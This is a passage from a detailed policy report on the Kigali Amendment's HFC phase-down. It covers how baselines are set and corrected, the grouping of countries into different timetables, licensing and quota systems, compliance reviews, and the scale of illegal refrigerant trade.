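Some of the margin that the ministry presented as a contribution to climate protection comes from the baseline. In 2023, before it had any limit, China consumed 769.4 million tonnes, only 85 per cent of its baseline, as EIA's *China's emissions of climate-harming refrigerants now more than a fifth* pointed out. Staying at that level would have given China between a third and a half of the margin stated for use, depending on the period. EIA calculated that China could increase its consumption by 45.2 million tonnes and still meet the 10 per cent cut in 2029.

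The rest of the margin would have to come from a real fall in consumption, to between 520 and 650 million tonnes a year. If the ministry's figures are right, that is a substantial reduction that the treaty did not require. The limits are annual, so China can't save the unused part of its limit for later years.

### Countries whose baselines came out low

The pandemic lowered the baselines of some small importers. Their economies shrank during the baseline years, their HFC imports fell, and the treaty would have based their limits on those low figures indefinitely.

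In 2023 the parties told the Implementation Committee, which reviews possible breaches, to defer any consideration of eight countries' compliance with their HFC limits until data for 2026 become available. The countries are Botswana, Cuba, Mauritius, Moldova, Mongolia, Rwanda, Saint Lucia and Turkmenistan. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/16* lists the grounds: each country had used less HFC in 2020–2022 than in 2018–2019, expected to exceed its baseline in 2024, and had written to the Secretariat about the problem. The parties did not change the baselines, and the countries must still make every effort to comply.

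Deferral was a cautious solution. A higher baseline would have permanently raised every limit because of a temporary shock, and other countries would have asked for the same. Deferring does little harm if consumption settles down, but if it doesn't, the parties will have to deal with the same baselines again in 2027.

At least two of the eight did not need it in 2024. Mongolia's consumption that year was 89 per cent above its 2020–2022 average but still 3 per cent below its baseline, according to EIA's table. Botswana's was 152 per cent above its average but 143 tonnes of CO2-equivalent below its limit, a margin equal to 100 kilograms of HFC-134a. The HCFC share, which makes many limits so loose, kept both countries within theirs. Botswana, Angola and Eritrea all finished almost exactly at their limits, which suggests that some governments issue import quotas up to the limit and that importers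 use all of them.

Other countries went well over. EIA found that 14 of the 122 countries with enough data had reported consumption above their baseline in their latest year, 11 of them by at least 25 per cent. Saint Lucia was among the 14. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2025) for the committee's autumn meeting gives details of several cases from 2024:

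| Country | Baseline, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Consumption in 2024 | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mali | 399,935 | 1,773,126 | 343% |
| Saint Vincent and the Grenadines | 25,280 | 45,975 | 82% |
| Zambia | 699,513 | 1,166,837 | 67% |

Mali said it had thought its 2020–2022 figures were provisional. It hadn't required import permits for HFCs in those years, so officials probably missed much of the gas, making its baseline too low. Zambia blamed a typing error, but the corrected figures it sent in were still above the limit.

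Saint Vincent's baseline seems to have been accurate but unrepresentative. A volcano erupted there in 2021, during the pandemic, and the country later rebuilt and added hotels, a port and more air conditioning. It proposed to return to compliance in 2034. Many committee members thought that was too slow, and one suggested 2029.

### Correcting faulty data

A country that believes its baseline data are wrong can ask to change them. It must identify the years affected, explain the error and support the new figures with documents such as licences, customs records and surveys. The Implementation Committee reviews the request, and the Meeting of the Parties decides.

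The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/9* sets out new data that the parties approved for eleven countries in November 2025. The revisions doubled Nigeria's recorded average HFC consumption for 2020–2022, from 9.5 to 19.3 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent, and raised Morocco's from 1.25 to 2.14 million. They cut Brazil's figure for 2022 by 10.3 million tonnes, which lowers its baseline by about 3.4 million.

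Guinea corrected both parts of the formula, in opposite directions:

| Guinea, tonnes of CO2-equivalent | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average HFC consumption, 2020–2022 | 1,343,328 | 1,779,953 |
| 65% of the HCFC baseline | 483,647 | 19,001 |
| HFC baseline | 1,826,975 | 1,798,954 |

Guinea had overstated its past HCFC use by a factor of about 25 and understated its HFC use by a quarter. The errors almost cancelled out, so correcting both lowered its baseline by only 1.5 per cent. Correcting only the HFC data would have raised the baseline by 24 per cent. The committee specifically asked Guinea for the HCFC correction, which Guinea had agreed to earlier but not submitted.

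Most of the errors came from weak record-keeping. The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (July 2025) reports that customs officers in several countries lacked separate codes for HFCs and their blends. Nigeria started licensing HFC imports only in 2021, after the first reference year, and its customs service couldn't enforce the licences without the codes. Tuvalu found four importers who had never had a licence. These countries discovered the gaps when they surveyed their markets to prepare plans for the Multilateral Fund. The treaty had given them years of notice, but many still had no working system for counting HFCs when their reference years began.

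Nine of the eleven approved changes raised the country's baseline. Missing paperwork tends to cause imports to be undercounted rather than overcounted, so this doesn't mean that the countries were cheating. But a country close to its limit has a strong reason to look for forgotten imports and little reason to look for errors that would lower its baseline. The Cook Islands had reported HFC-134a as HFC-143a, which has three times the GWP, and at first asked for a correction that would have cut its baseline by 12 per cent. It withdrew the request when the committee wanted more evidence. Brazil did go through with a correction that lowered its baseline.

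The hardest case so far is Armenia, which asked for a 56 per cent increase in its baseline. It belongs to the Eurasian Economic Union and doesn't monitor trade with other members at its border. Its representative estimated that 90 per cent of purchases had gone through two Russian online marketplaces. One found records of 7 tonnes delivered between 2020 and 2025, and the other supplied no data. Armenia had invoices for about 33 tonnes of HFCs for 2020, while the proposed revision for one baseline year came to 249 tonnes.

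Armenia's remaining evidence was a survey of users, which measures use rather than the supply that the treaty counts. The committee sympathised but refused to approve the change to Armenia's baseline, partly because other members of the same customs union could have made similar requests. It offered Armenia an independent check of its baseline years through the Multilateral Fund, which could produce a report in 2027.

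The committee had accepted weaker paperwork from Tuvalu, whose importers could provide no invoices. That was a sensible use of its time, because Tuvalu's revised consumption is equivalent to about half a tonne of HFC-134a a year. The Ozone Secretariat listed further requests from Armenia, Belize, Mali, Somalia and South Africa on the committee's agenda for 2026.

### Estimates where there are no data

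Some countries have had no HFC figures to correct. IIR's *Looking back on 2025* describes how analysts can estimate such a country's HFC consumption from its HCFC baseline. They assume that the country's share of total HFC consumption equals its share of the total HCFC baseline, so a country with 2 per cent of the HCFC baseline would be assigned 2 per cent of HFC consumption. Saudi Arabia and other large consumers of HCFCs have used this method.

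The estimate is better than nothing for planning, but it would make a poor baseline. In EIA's table, the HCFC share of Botswana's baseline is about 1.5 times its actual HFC use, while Serbia's is only 0.06 times. So two countries with the same HCFC history could differ in their HFC use by a factor of 26 and still get the same estimate. Saudi Arabia is in group 2, so it can still replace the estimate with real figures for 2024–2026 before the Secretariat sets its baseline.

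## Dividing countries into groups with different timetables

The percentage of its baseline that a country may use depends on the year and on the country's group. For earlier substances, the Montreal Protocol had at most two timetables, one for developed and one for developing countries. In Kigali, negotiators split both categories, which produced four. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's treaty text gives these steps, as percentages of baseline:

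| Step | Most developed countries | Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Article 5 group 1 | Article 5 group 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% from 2019 | 95% from 2020 | 100% from 2024 | 100% from 2028 |
| Second | 60% from 2024 | 65% from 2025 | 90% from 2029 | 90% from 2032 |
| Third | 30% from 2029 | 30% from 2029 | 70% from 2035 | 80% from 2037 |
| Fourth | 20% from 2034 | 20% from 2034 | 50% from 2040 | 70% from 2042 |
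| Last | 15% from 2036 | 15% from 2036 | 20% from 2045 | 15% from 2047 |

Each percentage applies every year until the next step. Countries that make HFCs apply the same percentages to their production baselines. A country with a baseline of 10 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent would have a 2035 limit of 2 million tonnes on either developed-country timetable, 7 million in group 1 and 9 million in group 2.

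The five eastern European and central Asian countries got a modest concession. They started a year later, and their limits for 2020 to 2028 add up to 7.35 times their yearly baseline, compared with 6.6 times for other developed countries. From 2029, their percentages are the same as other developed countries'. The larger HCFC share in their baselines, however, permanently raises every limit.

### Membership by name

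The amendment says that "the Parties may decide" to give a country one of the special timetables, and there is no test that a country can pass to enter either of the two smaller groups. The parties made their choices in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVIII/2*, which they adopted alongside the amendment in 2016. It names the five countries in the table and places ten others in group 2: India, Pakistan, Iran, Iraq and the six Gulf monarchies (Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar, Kuwait, Oman and Bahrain). All other developing countries are in group 1 by default.

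The decision gives no reason for choosing these countries. The Ozone Secretariat attributes group 2 to heat, because some alternatives available in 2016 worked less well in very hot countries. Heat only partly explains the grouping. The same decision sets a temperature test for a separate exemption and lists 34 countries that may use the exemption. Nine of the ten group 2 countries are on that list, but India is not, although parts of it get hot enough. The other 25 countries on the list, including Chad, Egypt and Nigeria, are in group 1.

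Azerbaijan's case shows that a list like this is hard to apply to a newcomer. Azerbaijan came under the amendment only in 2026 and asked for the timetable of the five. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *48th Meeting of the Open-ended Working Group* (2026), Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan and Bahrain supported the request in July. Canada, the European Union and the United States were willing to discuss it but asked for the reasons, the data and an explanation of what practical difference it would make. Canada also recalled that the original grouping had depended on how countries identified themselves rather than on objective criteria. Azerbaijan had made a similar proposal in 2019, and the parties forwarded the new one to their November meeting in Kigali.

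The practical difference would come mostly from the baseline. Suppose that a country's HFC use in the reference years averaged 100 units and that its HCFC baseline was 200:

| | Main developed-country rules | Rules for the five |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 100 + 15% of 200 = 130 | 100 + 25% of 200 = 150 |
| Limit in 2026 | 60% of 130 = 78 | 65% of 150 = 97.5 |
| Limit from 2036 | 15% of 130 = 19.5 | 15% of 150 = 22.5 |

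Azerbaijan's limit would be 25 per cent higher until 2028 and 15 per cent higher after that. The country may have good grounds for asking, but it's hard to tell because nobody wrote down what qualified the first five countries.

The steps follow the calendar, even for countries that ratify late. A developed country that joins in 2026 starts at 60 per cent of baseline and misses the five years at 90 per cent. It has had more years without a limit, but its later limits are no looser than those of countries that joined earlier. A timetable that started for each country when it ratified would have rewarded delay much more.

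Even the older division between developed and developing countries, which does have a numerical threshold, leaves room for negotiation. The State of Palestine has asked the parties to recognise it as an Article 5 party so that it can receive money from the Multilateral Fund. Many countries supported the request in 2025, but others had questions about Palestine's data and its ratification of earlier amendments. The parties postponed the matter at Palestine's request, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion by and information for the attention of the Thirty-Eighth* (2026).

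### Groups 1 and 2 on an equal baseline

Group 2 starts four years later than group 1 but ends at a lower level. Adding up what a country in each group may consume from 2028 to 2050, assuming both have the same baseline, shows how much extra consumption the delay allows. The totals are in baseline-years, each equal to one year's consumption at 100 per cent of baseline.

- Group 1: (1 × 1.0) + (6 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.7) + (5 × 0.5) + (6 × 0.2) = 13.6 baseline-years
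- Group 2: (4 × 1.0) + (5 × 0.9) + (5 × 0.8) + (5 × 0.7) + (4 × 0.15) = 16.6 baseline-years

The group 2 country may use 22 per cent more than the group 1 country. A third of the difference comes from 2045 and 2046, when group 1 is limited to 20 per cent of its baseline and group 2 to 70 per cent. The comparison understates group 2's advantage because it leaves out 2024 to 2027, when group 1 was under a freeze and group 2 had no limit.

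The lower final level does little to make up for this. It saves 0.05 baseline-years annually, so the two totals would not meet until 60 years after 2050. Officials who call group 2's 85 per cent reduction the deeper cut are right about the final level, but group 2's timetable is clearly more lenient for the rest of this century.

The groups also differ in when their largest cuts come. Group 2's last step takes it from 70 to 15 per cent of baseline, which is 55 of the 85 percentage points it has to cut. A country using its full limit would have to cut its consumption by 79 per cent from one year to the next. On the same measure, group 1's last step is a cut of 60 per cent. Most developed countries never have to cut by more than half at once, and their largest proportional cuts come in the middle of the timetable.

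### Late and steep cuts

A late deadline gives technology time to improve, and countries that move last can buy refrigerants and appliances that others have already tested and made cheaper. It also gives poor countries time to expand cooling. The *2024 Progress Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (Carvalho, Maranion and Walter-Terrinoni, 2024) gives HFC figures for three group 2 countries. Consumption rose by 37 per cent in India and 27 per cent in Pakistan between the two years that each had reported, but by only 5 per cent in Oman from 2019 to 2022.

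Another argument is that if a government has to cut before good alternatives exist, its manufacturers may rebuild their production lines twice, first for an interim gas and then for the final one. Decision XXVIII/2 mentions the wish to avoid such "double conversions" in connection with the phase-out of HCFCs.

That argument has weaknesses. Developing countries must stop using HCFCs by 2030, apart from a small allowance for servicing old equipment, but group 2's first HFC cut comes only in 2032. A factory that gives up HCFC-22 in 2029 may well choose R-410A, because its country's HFC limit is still loose, and have to convert again later. The late timetable would then have caused the double conversion. The parties also agreed that the Multilateral Fund could pay for many second conversions, which moves part of the cost from the factory to the donor countries.

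The country from the earlier example, whose whole baseline was 100 tonnes of R-410A, illustrates the risk of a late, steep cut. If it moves to group 2 and switches completely to HFC-32, it can use 216 tonnes a year until the end of 2046, but only 46 tonnes a year from 2047. A single, fairly easy change of refrigerant would let its air-conditioning industry more than double before the drop.

An air conditioner bought in 2046 may need refills into the 2060s. If servicing takes 40 per cent of the country's gas in 2046, old equipment will need about 87 tonnes in 2047, nearly twice that year's limit, even if factories put no HFCs into new machines. If servicing took the same share in a group 1 country just before its last cut in 2045, the new limit would be just enough to cover it. Gas recovered from scrapped machines could fill some of the gap, but only if the country has built a system for collecting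 it well before 2047.

The early steps also test very little, because a government could comply for nineteen years without dealing with the uses that are hardest to phase out. Many governments in the same region would then face the same steep cut at the same time, and they would have strong reason to ask together for more time.

Negotiators did include one measure to discourage companies from building up HFC industries during the wait. The Multilateral Fund will not pay to convert manufacturing capacity installed after 1 January 2020 in group 1 countries or after 1 January 2024 in group 2 countries. An Indian company that opens an HFC air-conditioner factory in 2030 therefore can't expect the Fund to pay for converting it.

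The market may also limit a country's HFC use before its timetable does. Some group 2 countries export much of their equipment and have to satisfy buyers in countries with tighter limits. A gas may also disappear from the market while a country is still allowed to use it. Carvalho and her co-authors report that production of HFC-365mfc, which manufacturers used to make foam, ended in September 2023. They also warn that falling HFC use in Europe and the United States could affect the supply and price of the gas used in medical inhalers in developing countries, including India.

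### Technology reviews and the two-year deferral

Because nobody in 2016 could know what refrigerants would be on sale in the 2040s, the parties asked the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel to review the alternatives to HFCs in 2022 and every five years after that. The next review is due in 2027, two years before three of the four groups have to make cuts. The reviews are advisory and do not change any limit automatically.

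In the decision, the parties also asked the panel to do a one-time technology review for group 2, four or five years before 2028. The parties could then consider deferring the group's compliance with the freeze by two years to deal with "growth above a certain threshold in relevant sectors". The decision does not define the threshold.

A working group of twelve experts, half of them from developing countries, presented the results in July 2024. It compared the availability of alternatives in the two developing-country groups, using criteria such as cost, safety and ease of servicing. On most criteria, Carvalho and colleagues found nothing that distinguished group 2 from group 1. Hydrocarbon refrigerators were already widespread in most group 2 countries, and smaller air conditioners using HFC-32 or the blend R-454B were becoming more common. Only small uses, such as refrigerated lorries and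 freezers that keep vaccines at −70°C, still depended on gases with a very high GWP.

The only criterion that distinguished group 2 was whether a technology was "technically proven". Even when a system works well in developed countries, local manufacturers or customers may doubt it, for example because they lack spare parts or trained technicians, or because air conditioners lose capacity and efficiency in extreme heat. These doubts are a real obstacle, but training and testing can remove some of them within a few years.

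The experts made no recommendation on a deferral, left changes to the timetable to the parties, and did not assess whether particular countries could comply. They also did not assess conditions in each national market, so the review gave the parties little help with the clause's question about growth. But it did weaken the technical case for treating group 2 differently.

The parties did not grant a deferral. In the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/10*, they noted that demand for cooling equipment in several group 2 countries could be considerable, and asked the panel for an update in its 2026 assessment. The update is to cover costs, supply chains, safety standards and ways to overcome barriers, in order "to prepare for the hydrofluorocarbon freeze". As of October 2026, the freeze was still due in 2028.

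A deferral would probably do limited harm by itself. If a country's consumption equalled its baseline in 2027 and grew by 8 per cent a year, two years without a freeze would let it consume an extra amount equal to a quarter of its annual baseline. But in 2030 it would have to cut consumption by 14 per cent to return to its baseline, and might then ask for another deferral.

### Tightening the limits by adjustment

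The parties can tighten any of the four timetables through an adjustment, which binds countries without new ratification. They have used this power repeatedly for ozone-depleting substances. The 1987 treaty required developed countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in 1990, the parties changed this to a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date forward.

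For HFCs, an adjustment could make group 2's last step smaller. If the parties lowered its limit for 2042 to 2046 from 70 to 40 per cent, the final cut would shrink from 55 percentage points to 25. The change would also remove 1.5 baseline-years, half of group 2's advantage over group 1 up to 2050. But governments would have to agree well in advance, because manufacturers need years to change their products.

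Group 2 could probably block such a change in practice, although the rules allow a two-thirds majority to adopt an adjustment and the group's ten countries are a small minority of the nearly 150 Article 5 parties. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin noted in July 2026 that a vote on a committee's membership would have been the first ever under the Montreal Protocol, but the parties avoided it by reaching consensus. If the parties keep deciding everything this way, a few determined countries can hold up an adjustment.

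### Old categories and today's economies

Article 5 status still depends on CFC and halon use before 1999, so some rich countries now have more time than much poorer ones. Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, which are among the world's richest countries per person, are in group 2, which has the latest timetable. Tajikistan and Uzbekistan are far poorer but have a developed-country timetable. Between 2028 and 2050, that timetable permits total HFC use equal to 4.8 years at the baseline level, compared with 16.6 years for group 2. Once it has ratified, Qatar could therefore use about three and a half times as much as Tajikistan over that period if their baselines were equal.

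Funding matches national income slightly more closely than the limits do, since the United Arab Emirates receives no assistance from the Multilateral Fund. But the amendment has no provision for moving a country to an earlier timetable when it becomes richer.

China's place in group 1 matters far more for the climate than the Gulf states' place in group 2. China's consumption baseline is 0.904 billion tonnes of CO2-equivalent, so the group 1 timetable allows it to consume 12.3 billion tonnes from 2028 to 2050. The main developed-country timetable would allow only 4.3 billion with the same baseline. By comparison, if India's baseline turns out to be 0.15 billion tonnes, being in group 2 rather than group 1 will allow it to consume about 0.45 billion tonnes more over the same period.

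The criticism that the groups fit badly is correct, and the poor fit matters a lot for China. The usual reply is that listing countries by name made the agreement possible. Governments reached a deal only after an all-night session, and the countries that most wanted extra time could get it without slowing down everyone else. A general test might have been fairer but worked less well. The decision's temperature test would have let 25 more countries into group 2 and kept India out. An income test would have given the Gulf states an earlier timetable, and they could have refused to agree.

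This reply is plausible, and Canada's remark about self-identification supports the idea that the groups came out of bargaining, though nobody can show that the talks would have failed without them. The reply is also a much better defence of using these groups in 2016 than of still using them in 2046. The negotiators could have named the countries and also set a date for reviewing the lists, or an income level at which a country would move to an earlier timetable. They did neither, and any change now needs the support of countries that benefit from the current groups.

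### Results of the first steps

Developed countries have faced the most demanding limits so far, because for most of them the limit fell by a third in 2024. The Ozone Secretariat's finding that all but one had met their targets refers to the steps of the main timetable, so it is weaker evidence of whether the five countries with their own timetable have complied. Those five had to cut by only 5 per cent in 2020. Their 35 per cent cut applied from 2025, and governments had until 30 September 2026 to report data for that year. Kazakhstan is one of the five countries named in the decision, but it has no limit to meet because it has not ratified the amendment.

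According to the Secretariat, almost all group 1 countries met their freeze in 2024. That is a little generous, since EIA (2025) found 14 countries above their baselines. Two of them had consumed more than double their baseline, and eight of the 14 exceeded theirs despite already having an approved plan for meeting their limits. The freeze was also easy to meet for countries with a large HCFC share in their baselines.

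Group 2 countries have not had to meet a limit yet, and the 2028 freeze won't apply to Iran, Iraq or Qatar unless they ratify the amendment.

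## Licensing trade and reporting the figures

A government has to know how much HFC enters and leaves the country to keep its consumption under a limit. Article 4B(2 bis), which the Kigali Amendment added to the Protocol, therefore requires each party to license imports and exports of HFCs, whether new, used, recycled or reclaimed. Recycling gives used gas a basic cleaning, while reclaiming restores it to about the quality of new gas. Trade in used gas doesn't count towards a country's consumption, so if only new gas needed a licence, an importer could label new gas as used and avoid the limit.

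The treaty text published by the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office required countries to set up a licensing system by 1 January 2019 or within three months of the amendment taking effect for them, whichever was later. Developing countries could wait until 1 January 2021. This delay was badly timed for setting baselines, because group 1 countries could go through the first of their three reference years without licensing HFC imports, as Nigeria did.

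A licence permits a company to trade, or to bring in a particular shipment. A quota caps how much the company may trade in a year. The treaty requires licences but leaves quotas to national law. With licences alone, a country could lawfully approve every shipment and still exceed its limit. If the limit is 2.7 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and 30 licensed importers each bring in 100,000 tonnes, the total is 3 million. UNEP's OzonAction programme, in a text on the trade site Refindustry, also describes licensing as more effective when combined with quotas.

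### How governments divide the quota

Most quota systems give companies shares based on their past trade. The Ozone Secretariat's *Breakout Groups*, a summary of discussions among officials in Nairobi in November 2025, lists this as a core feature, along with some flexibility for new companies and a way to reassign unused quota. The choice of which past years to count strongly affects how companies behave.

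The United States passed its HFC law, the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, in December 2020. The Environmental Protection Agency then based each company's share of permits on its three highest years between 2011 and 2019. Those years were already over, so companies could not raise their share by selling more. The method favours companies that were large before the law existed and gives them valuable permits for free.

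China based its production quotas on output in 2020–2022, as its producers had expected. It also caps how much each producer may sell at home. The domestic cap matters because China's consumption limit is about half its production limit.

Under its 2024 regulation, the European Union recalculates each company's share of the HFC quota at least every three years, based on what it has lawfully put on the market, and reserves some quota for newcomers. A company that stops selling gradually loses its share, which discourages hoarding but also gives companies a reason to keep selling HFCs. The EU charges €3 per tonne of CO2-equivalent, so the quota for a tonne of HFC-134a costs €4,290 and the quota for a tonne of HFC-32 costs €2,025. Importers of air conditioners filled with HFCs must also account for the gas under the quota, although the treaty doesn't count it as an import.

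The American choice of years seems the best of the three for a new limit, because it avoids a race for quota. It becomes less suitable as the market grows less like that of 2011–2019. An auction would not reward past sales at all, but companies with little cash might lose out.

### One shipment from quota to compliance review

The group 1 country in the baseline example has a yearly limit of 2,726,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent until 2028. For 2026, its government gives one importer 5 per cent of that limit, or 136,325 tonnes. The importer orders 20 tonnes of R-410A, which count as 41,750 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

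The importer applies for a licence before the gas leaves port. The national ozone unit, the office that runs the treaty's controls, checks that the company is registered and has enough quota left. It can also use a voluntary exchange called informal prior informed consent (iPIC) to ask its counterpart in the exporting country whether the seller is authorised.

When the cylinders arrive in March, a customs officer compares them with the declaration and the licence. If everything matches, the ozone unit deducts the shipment from the quota. The importer then has 94,575 tonnes of CO2 equivalent left for the year, enough for another 45 tonnes of R-410A or 140 tonnes of HFC-32.

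The EU has automated much of this. More than 2,500 customs offices in 27 countries use one central database, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *EU licensing & custom controls* (2025), a presentation by a European Commission official. The system checks every shipment against the company's licence and quota, and deducts the gas from the quota in real time. It uses customs codes of up to 12 digits to tell individual HFCs and common blends apart.

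The government must report its production, imports and exports for 2026 to the Ozone Secretariat by 30 September 2027, under Article 7 of the Protocol. The report contains annual totals for each substance, so the Secretariat does not see the licence for this shipment. A country may report a blend either as a whole or as its ingredients. If officials mistakenly enter both the 20 tonnes of R-410A and its ingredients, 10 tonnes each of HFC-32 and HFC-125, the shipment counts twice, as 83,500 tonnes of CO2-equivalent.

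Zambia made this mistake. After it removed the duplicates and checked the results against its tax authority's import records, its reported consumption for 2024 fell below its limit, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee* (2026). The committee closed the case in July 2026, a year and a half after 2024 ended.

The Secretariat compares each country's total with its limit and asks any country over its limit to explain. If the explanation isn't enough, the Implementation Committee takes up the case and may recommend a decision to the Meeting of the Parties. For a shipment in March 2026, that decision could come in November 2027 at the earliest, so only the country's own licences and quotas can stop an excess while it is happening.

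Reporting is often late but nearly complete. EIA (2025), in its October briefing for the Nairobi talks, found that 17.7 per cent of parties missed the September deadline in 2023, the worst result in ten years. By 31 October 2025, 194 of 198 parties had reported their 2024 data, according to the *Summary of the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (Sollberger, Chasek and colleagues, 2025). By July 2026, only Armenia's report was missing.

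The Secretariat can also compare one country's exports with another's imports. Exporters named the destination for 99 per cent of the exports they reported for 2024, but importers named the source for only 72 per cent of imports, because naming it is voluntary. In April 2026, the Secretariat offered the importers' figures to the 71 parties that importers had listed as exporters, and 25 asked to see them. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a ship that leaves in December and arrives in January, but governments have to compare the figures before they can investigate.

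### What happens to countries over their limit

The committee usually asks for a plan and gives the country time. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines consumed 82 per cent more than its limit in 2024. In January 2025, it restricted its imports to about 68 per cent below the 2024 level. It complied that year, but its technicians ran short of gas for repairs. The government raised the quota for 2026 and plans to return to compliance by 2027. A quota can reduce imports quickly, but a government may not be able to keep it that low if people need the gas for existing equipment.

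Tajikistan's case looks harder. Its consumption was 8 per cent above its limit in both 2023 and 2024. The limit fell by almost a third in 2025, so unchanged consumption would have been 57 per cent above the new limit. By July 2026, Tajikistan had not sent the plan the parties had asked for.

The parties' strongest measure is to suspend a country's rights under the treaty. They first used it in November 2025, when they banned HCFC trade with North Korea, which had repeatedly exceeded its limits. The ban probably has little direct effect, since no party had reported exporting HCFCs to North Korea after 2021. North Korea attributes its excess to UN sanctions, which have cut off the equipment and money it expected for its phase-out.

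The committee can also gather information inside a country, but only if that country invites it. An Ozone Secretariat official told members in July 2026 that, as far as he knew, the committee had never done this. In practice, the review depends on figures governments supply about themselves.

### Moving limits between countries

Two rules let countries share their limits. The first, Article 2(5), allows any party to transfer part of its production limit to another for one or more years, if their combined production stays within their combined limits. If country A may produce 10 million tonnes of CO2-equivalent and country B 6 million, A can close a factory and transfer 2 million tonnes to B. Each may then produce 8 million.

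This lets companies concentrate production in the cheapest or cleanest factories. B's consumption limit stays the same, so if B was already at that limit, it must export the extra 2 million tonnes.

The weakness is that a country may transfer an allowance it would not have used. Suppose A would have produced only 7 million tonnes anyway. The two countries would have produced 13 million tonnes without the transfer, but with it they can produce 15 million and still comply. China would have a lot to transfer, because its production has been far below its limit since 2024.

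The second rule, Article 2(8), allows members of a regional economic organisation such as the EU to meet their limits jointly. For older substances the rule covered only consumption, and the Kigali Amendment extended it to HFC production. If two members have consumption limits of 6 and 4 million tonnes, they may consume 7 and 3 million, because the total is still 10 million.

Joint limits suit the EU because goods cross its internal borders without customs checks. A gas cylinder that enters through Rotterdam may end up in Poland, and customs would not record the second journey. With a joint limit, the EU can count the gas once, when it enters the common market. Armenia also belongs to a customs union but has its own HFC limit, so it must itself account for gas it buys from other members.

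### Licensing systems on paper and in practice

Nearly all parties to the Kigali Amendment say that they have a licensing system:

| Year | Parties to the amendment | Reported a licensing system | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 155 | 140 | 90% |
| 2024 | 160 | 154 | 96% |
| 2025 | 169 | 162 | 96% |

The figures come from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXV/19*, *Decision XXXVI/15* and *Decision XXXVII/10*. In the last of these, the parties urged Djibouti and San Marino to report. San Marino had accepted the amendment in 2020. Four countries that had not ratified already had HFC licensing systems, and many others could build on their systems for ozone-depleting substances. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXV/15*, 192 of the 194 parties required to license those substances had complied.

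These counts say little about how well the systems work. A party has to report that it has set up a system, and as EIA points out, no one independently checks whether it meets the treaty's requirements. EIA also summarises a 2025 review by the Secretariat of 100 licensing systems:

| Feature | Systems, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Mandatory reporting mentioned | 79 |
| Licence for exports explicitly mentioned | 70 |
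| Separate licence for each shipment | 29 |
| Fully electronic and integrated with customs | 25 |
| Controls on transit trade | about 25 |

The export figure is the most surprising, because the treaty requires licences for exports. Some of the other 30 countries may license exports without saying so in the documents the Secretariat reviewed, and a country with no HFCs to export loses little by leaving the rule out. The gap in transit controls is probably more serious. Smugglers can send gas to a free trade zone, relabel it there and ship it on, leaving neither the first exporter nor the final importer with an accurate record.

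Licences for individual shipments matter because a customs officer can't tell from a general annual licence how much of its quota a company has already used. Many developing countries still keep these records on paper, according to the Ozone Secretariat. An importer could then use the same quota at two ports before anyone compared the files.

### The scale of illegal trade

Governments had reported 1,107 cases of illegal trade by April 2026, involving about 3,700 tonnes of gas, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Compilation of information provided by parties on illegal trade in controlled substances* (2026). The cases go back to 2002 and include CFCs and HCFCs. Developing countries alone consumed 644,832 tonnes of HFCs in 2023, so illegal trade would be negligible if the reported cases were the only ones.

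Reported cases almost certainly understate illegal trade. Reporting is voluntary, and only 51 parties have ever reported a case. Seven EU countries account for 714 of the cases and the United States for 166, while China has reported 16. These differences probably reflect who looks for illegal gas and admits to finding it more than where the gas goes. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Outcomes of the informal meeting on facilitating implementation of the Montreal Protocol* (2025), officials at the Nairobi talks said some governments worry that reporting illegal trade will make their licensing look bad.

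Estimates for Europe are far higher. In 2022, the European industry estimated illegal trade at up to 30 per cent of the market. Legal producers have an interest in a high number because they lose sales to smugglers, but a 2019 government survey of car repair shops in the German state of Hessen also found that about 25 per cent of the HFC-134a used in the region was illegal. The survey covered one gas in one region, so it can't confirm the figure for Europe, but it suggests that illegal trade can be substantial even in countries with strict controls.

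Smuggling methods are mostly simple. In 168 of the reported cases, traders declared the gas as something else, and in many others they hid it or imported it without a licence or quota. Where governments recorded how they found the gas, they mostly named random checks, document checks and physical inspections. Tip-offs led to only 25 cases. Officials used refrigerant identifiers, which analyse a cylinder's contents, in 13 cases, and the iPIC exchange between governments prevented one case.

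EIA calculates that a tonne of smuggled HFCs can yield a profit of more than €20,000 in the EU. One of the penalties governments reported was a fine of $40,000 for 22.9 tonnes of HCFC-22, or about $1,750 a tonne. That case involved a different gas and possibly a different market, and smugglers often lose the gas as well, but a fine of that size would be a minor cost to someone who is rarely caught. The EU now requires its members to set maximum fines of at least five times the market value of the gas.

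HFCs are also harder to police than the HCFCs before them. When developing countries froze their HCFC use in 2013, they were using eight HCFCs, two of which made up more than 96 per cent of the total. In 2023 they reported 58 HFCs and blends. Most quota systems also can't be used to trace illegal gas once it is inside a country, because they control imports rather than sales. In the Hessen survey, 68 per cent of respondents didn't know whether the gas they bought was covered by a quota. Germany has since required every seller in the supply chain to document the gas's link to a quota.

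### The dispute over stronger rules

Governments negotiated over two proposals in July 2026. The African Group asked for practical help, including standard procedures for handling seizures, a study of free licensing software and an assessment of training needs. Canada, Australia, the EU, Norway and Switzerland wanted to close gaps in licensing, for example by encouraging countries to cover transit trade and free trade zones. They also wanted the Secretariat to name the parties that had missed the September reporting deadline.

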